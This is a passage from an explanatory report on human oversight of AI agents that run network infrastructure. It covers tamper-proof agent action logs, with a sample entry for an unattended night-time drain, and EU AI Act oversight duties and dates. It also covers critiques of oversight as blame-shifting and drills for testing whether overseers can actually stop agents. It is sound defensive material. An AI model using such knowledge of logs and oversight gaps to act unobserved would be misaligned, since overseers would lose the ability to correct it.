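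Each agent needs its own identity. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want each agent to have a complete, unalterable record from which authorised people can reconstruct what it did. If an agent uses an engineer's login, its actions will be logged under the name of someone who may never have seen them. The identity should include the versions of the model and its instructions, because an agent with the same name may behave differently in June than it did in January.

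The second record is a log of actions. An entry for one delegated drain might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Drained cell C of the checkout service, 3 December 2026, 02:14 to 02:24 |
| Agent | incident-agent-07, model version 12, instructions version 31 |
| Authority | Night-time drain permission, version 3; owner's name; no individual approval |
| Evidence | 6% errors on C from 02:06, almost none on the other cells; links to saved graphs and logs |
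| Gateway checks | Incident open; all cells at 60%; predicted load on the other four 75%; no conflicting action |
| Result | Alert cleared at 02:25; highest load on any other cell 76% |
| People told | On-call engineer notified at 02:14; opened the message at 06:50 |
| Left to do | C is still drained; the checkout team must repair it before the morning peak |

The gateway should write this entry, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it. The time the engineer opened the message is worth recording because it shows that nobody was watching that night.

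A good record also lets someone repeat the check. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes a tool at the French grid operator RTE that connects AI agents to simulation software and can export a standalone program for auditing a study. The tool is for studies rather than live control, but a gateway could likewise save the figures behind its capacity check so that an investigator can rerun the calculation.

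This much detail is impractical for the sending-rate controller. At 100 bytes per decision, one connection would produce 72 megabytes an hour, and 10,000 connections would produce 720 gigabytes. The team can instead record the controller's version and limits, a sample of decisions, and everything in the few seconds around each switch to the basic controller.

The third record lists every change to a level or limit, with the date, the old and new values, who made the change and why. If the team lowers the load limit from 72% to 67.5% in June, an investigator without this record might conclude that a drain in May at 70% broke the rules.

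### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. A network company that builds a controller for its own use is both provider and deployer.

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, and they must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

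- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

None of this requires a person to approve each action, and Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act doesn't prohibit fully automated operation. However, the requirement that the system stop "in a safe state" rules out some stop buttons. For instance, a button that stops the sending-rate controller would have to leave another controller in charge.

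The wording on automation bias is weaker, because an engineer can know about over-reliance and still approve a bad drain after fifty good ones. A company would learn far more by measuring how many bad proposals its engineers catch than by trying to satisfy the requirement with a training slide.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell affected workers and their representatives before using it in the workplace.

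Companies still lack an agreed way to show that they comply with the AI Act's human oversight requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that Article 14 particularly addresses risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and cybersecurity. A provider that follows an official "harmonised standard" is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for AI systems, on quality management.

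### When a network controller is high-risk

Most controllers that route traffic or drain servers will probably fall outside the high-risk class. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the Commission's draft guidelines, gives three conditions for AI in infrastructure, all of which must hold:

1. The system's intended use is as a safety component.
2. That use is part of running critical digital infrastructure, managing road traffic, or supplying water, gas, heat or electricity.
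3. A government has designated the company using it as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

The same controller can therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of performance, efficiency or automation doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

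The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples from the draft guidelines, which classify AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not AI that optimises a network, predicts its load or manages trouble tickets. On this reading, neither the sending-rate controller nor the cell-drain agent is high-risk, even if a mistake by either would cost millions.

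The exception for dangerous failures makes some cases harder to decide. For example, an agent might reroute traffic on a network that carries emergency calls. Its purpose is to improve the service, but a failure could leave someone unable to call an ambulance, and these two considerations support opposite conclusions. The Commission's draft examples, published two months before the amendment took effect, don't settle this.

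The electricity examples are also hard to reconcile. AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution or grid stability is high-risk, but AI that detects anomalies for a human operator to check is not. The Commission excludes a system that warns of coming outages, partly because a false warning doesn't cause an outage. This reasoning overlooks missed warnings, which matter more once operators rely on the system. A company can't count on an approval step to take its system out of the high-risk class. *EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that human involvement doesn't change the classification under the draft.

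The guidelines will not be binding. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the target for adopting the final version is the end of 2026, and national authorities are expected to follow its approach from 2027.

AI inside a regulated product can also be high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside safety assessment. The amendment helps makers of radio equipment because an assessment no longer meets the second condition if it is required only for radio spectrum or interference risks that don't affect health and safety.

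Companies still have duties for systems outside the high-risk class. The amended AI Act requires providers and deployers of any AI system to support their staff's understanding of AI, though not to guarantee a particular level. Telecommunications, electricity and cybersecurity rules may also apply, as may US state laws if the company operates there. A system's classification under the Act doesn't determine whether these other rules apply, so a company should check each set separately and record why it thinks a controller is or isn't covered.

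### The dates after the amendment

Articles 14 and 26 did not yet apply to anyone in December 2026. The amendment postponed them, along with the other main requirements for high-risk systems, to two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components of critical digital infrastructure and electricity supply.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

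A high-risk system already in use before the date the rules apply to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendment doesn't specify whether retraining a controller every month counts as a significant change. A company that plans to rely on the exemption should record what changed in each new version.

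### When oversight mainly shifts the blame

Some critics think rules like these can do harm. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that people generally can't perform the oversight such policies expect of them, and that requiring it makes faulty systems look acceptable. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how, after an accident, the person nearest the machine can take the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

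The evidence on approval screens and takeovers supports Green's first point. If reviewers catch few dangerous requests, a rule that requires review adds little safety but puts a person's approval on record for every mistake. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes an expert who complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". Blame can also easily fall on a person, as when Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to "user error" although the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

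In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver cannot show what went wrong because there is no record of whether the sensors, the training data or something else failed. They want accountability to stay with those who design, make and deploy such systems.

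These are good objections to putting the whole burden on the on-call engineer, but weaker objections to naming a person at all. Unless someone is responsible for the night-time drains, nobody has the job of reading the log, noticing that the agent has attributed three database faults to cell C, and tightening the rule. The named person should be able to change the permission and pay for better safeguards, which usually means a manager rather than whoever is on call.

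### Checking that an overseer can do the job

A job title doesn't show that a person can oversee anything. Companies can test for authority, time and information separately.

| What the overseer needs | Evidence that they have it | Evidence that they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | They have stopped an agent or refused to renew a permission, and the decision held | They need a manager's consent to stop it, or colleagues penalise them for delays |
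| Time | Their slowest takeover in drills is shorter than the time until harm | They are on call for several services that could fail together |
| Information | They can say which cells are drained and why without asking the agent, and they catch most planted errors | They see only the agent's summary |

If an overseer has never refused an agent's action, the agent may be excellent or the overseer may have no real authority. Drills and planted errors help to show which is the case. Tests of whether an overseer can take over in time should include simultaneous failures. If a takeover needs 13 minutes and harm begins after 15, one engineer can handle one failing service. If two services fail at once and the engineer handles them in turn, the second takeover isn't finished until 26 minutes after the failure, so the company needs a second person or an automatic fallback.

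Investigators should use the same results after an accident. If drills had shown that engineers needed 17 minutes and the cells overloaded after 15, they should ask the owner of the permission why the agent was still acting alone.
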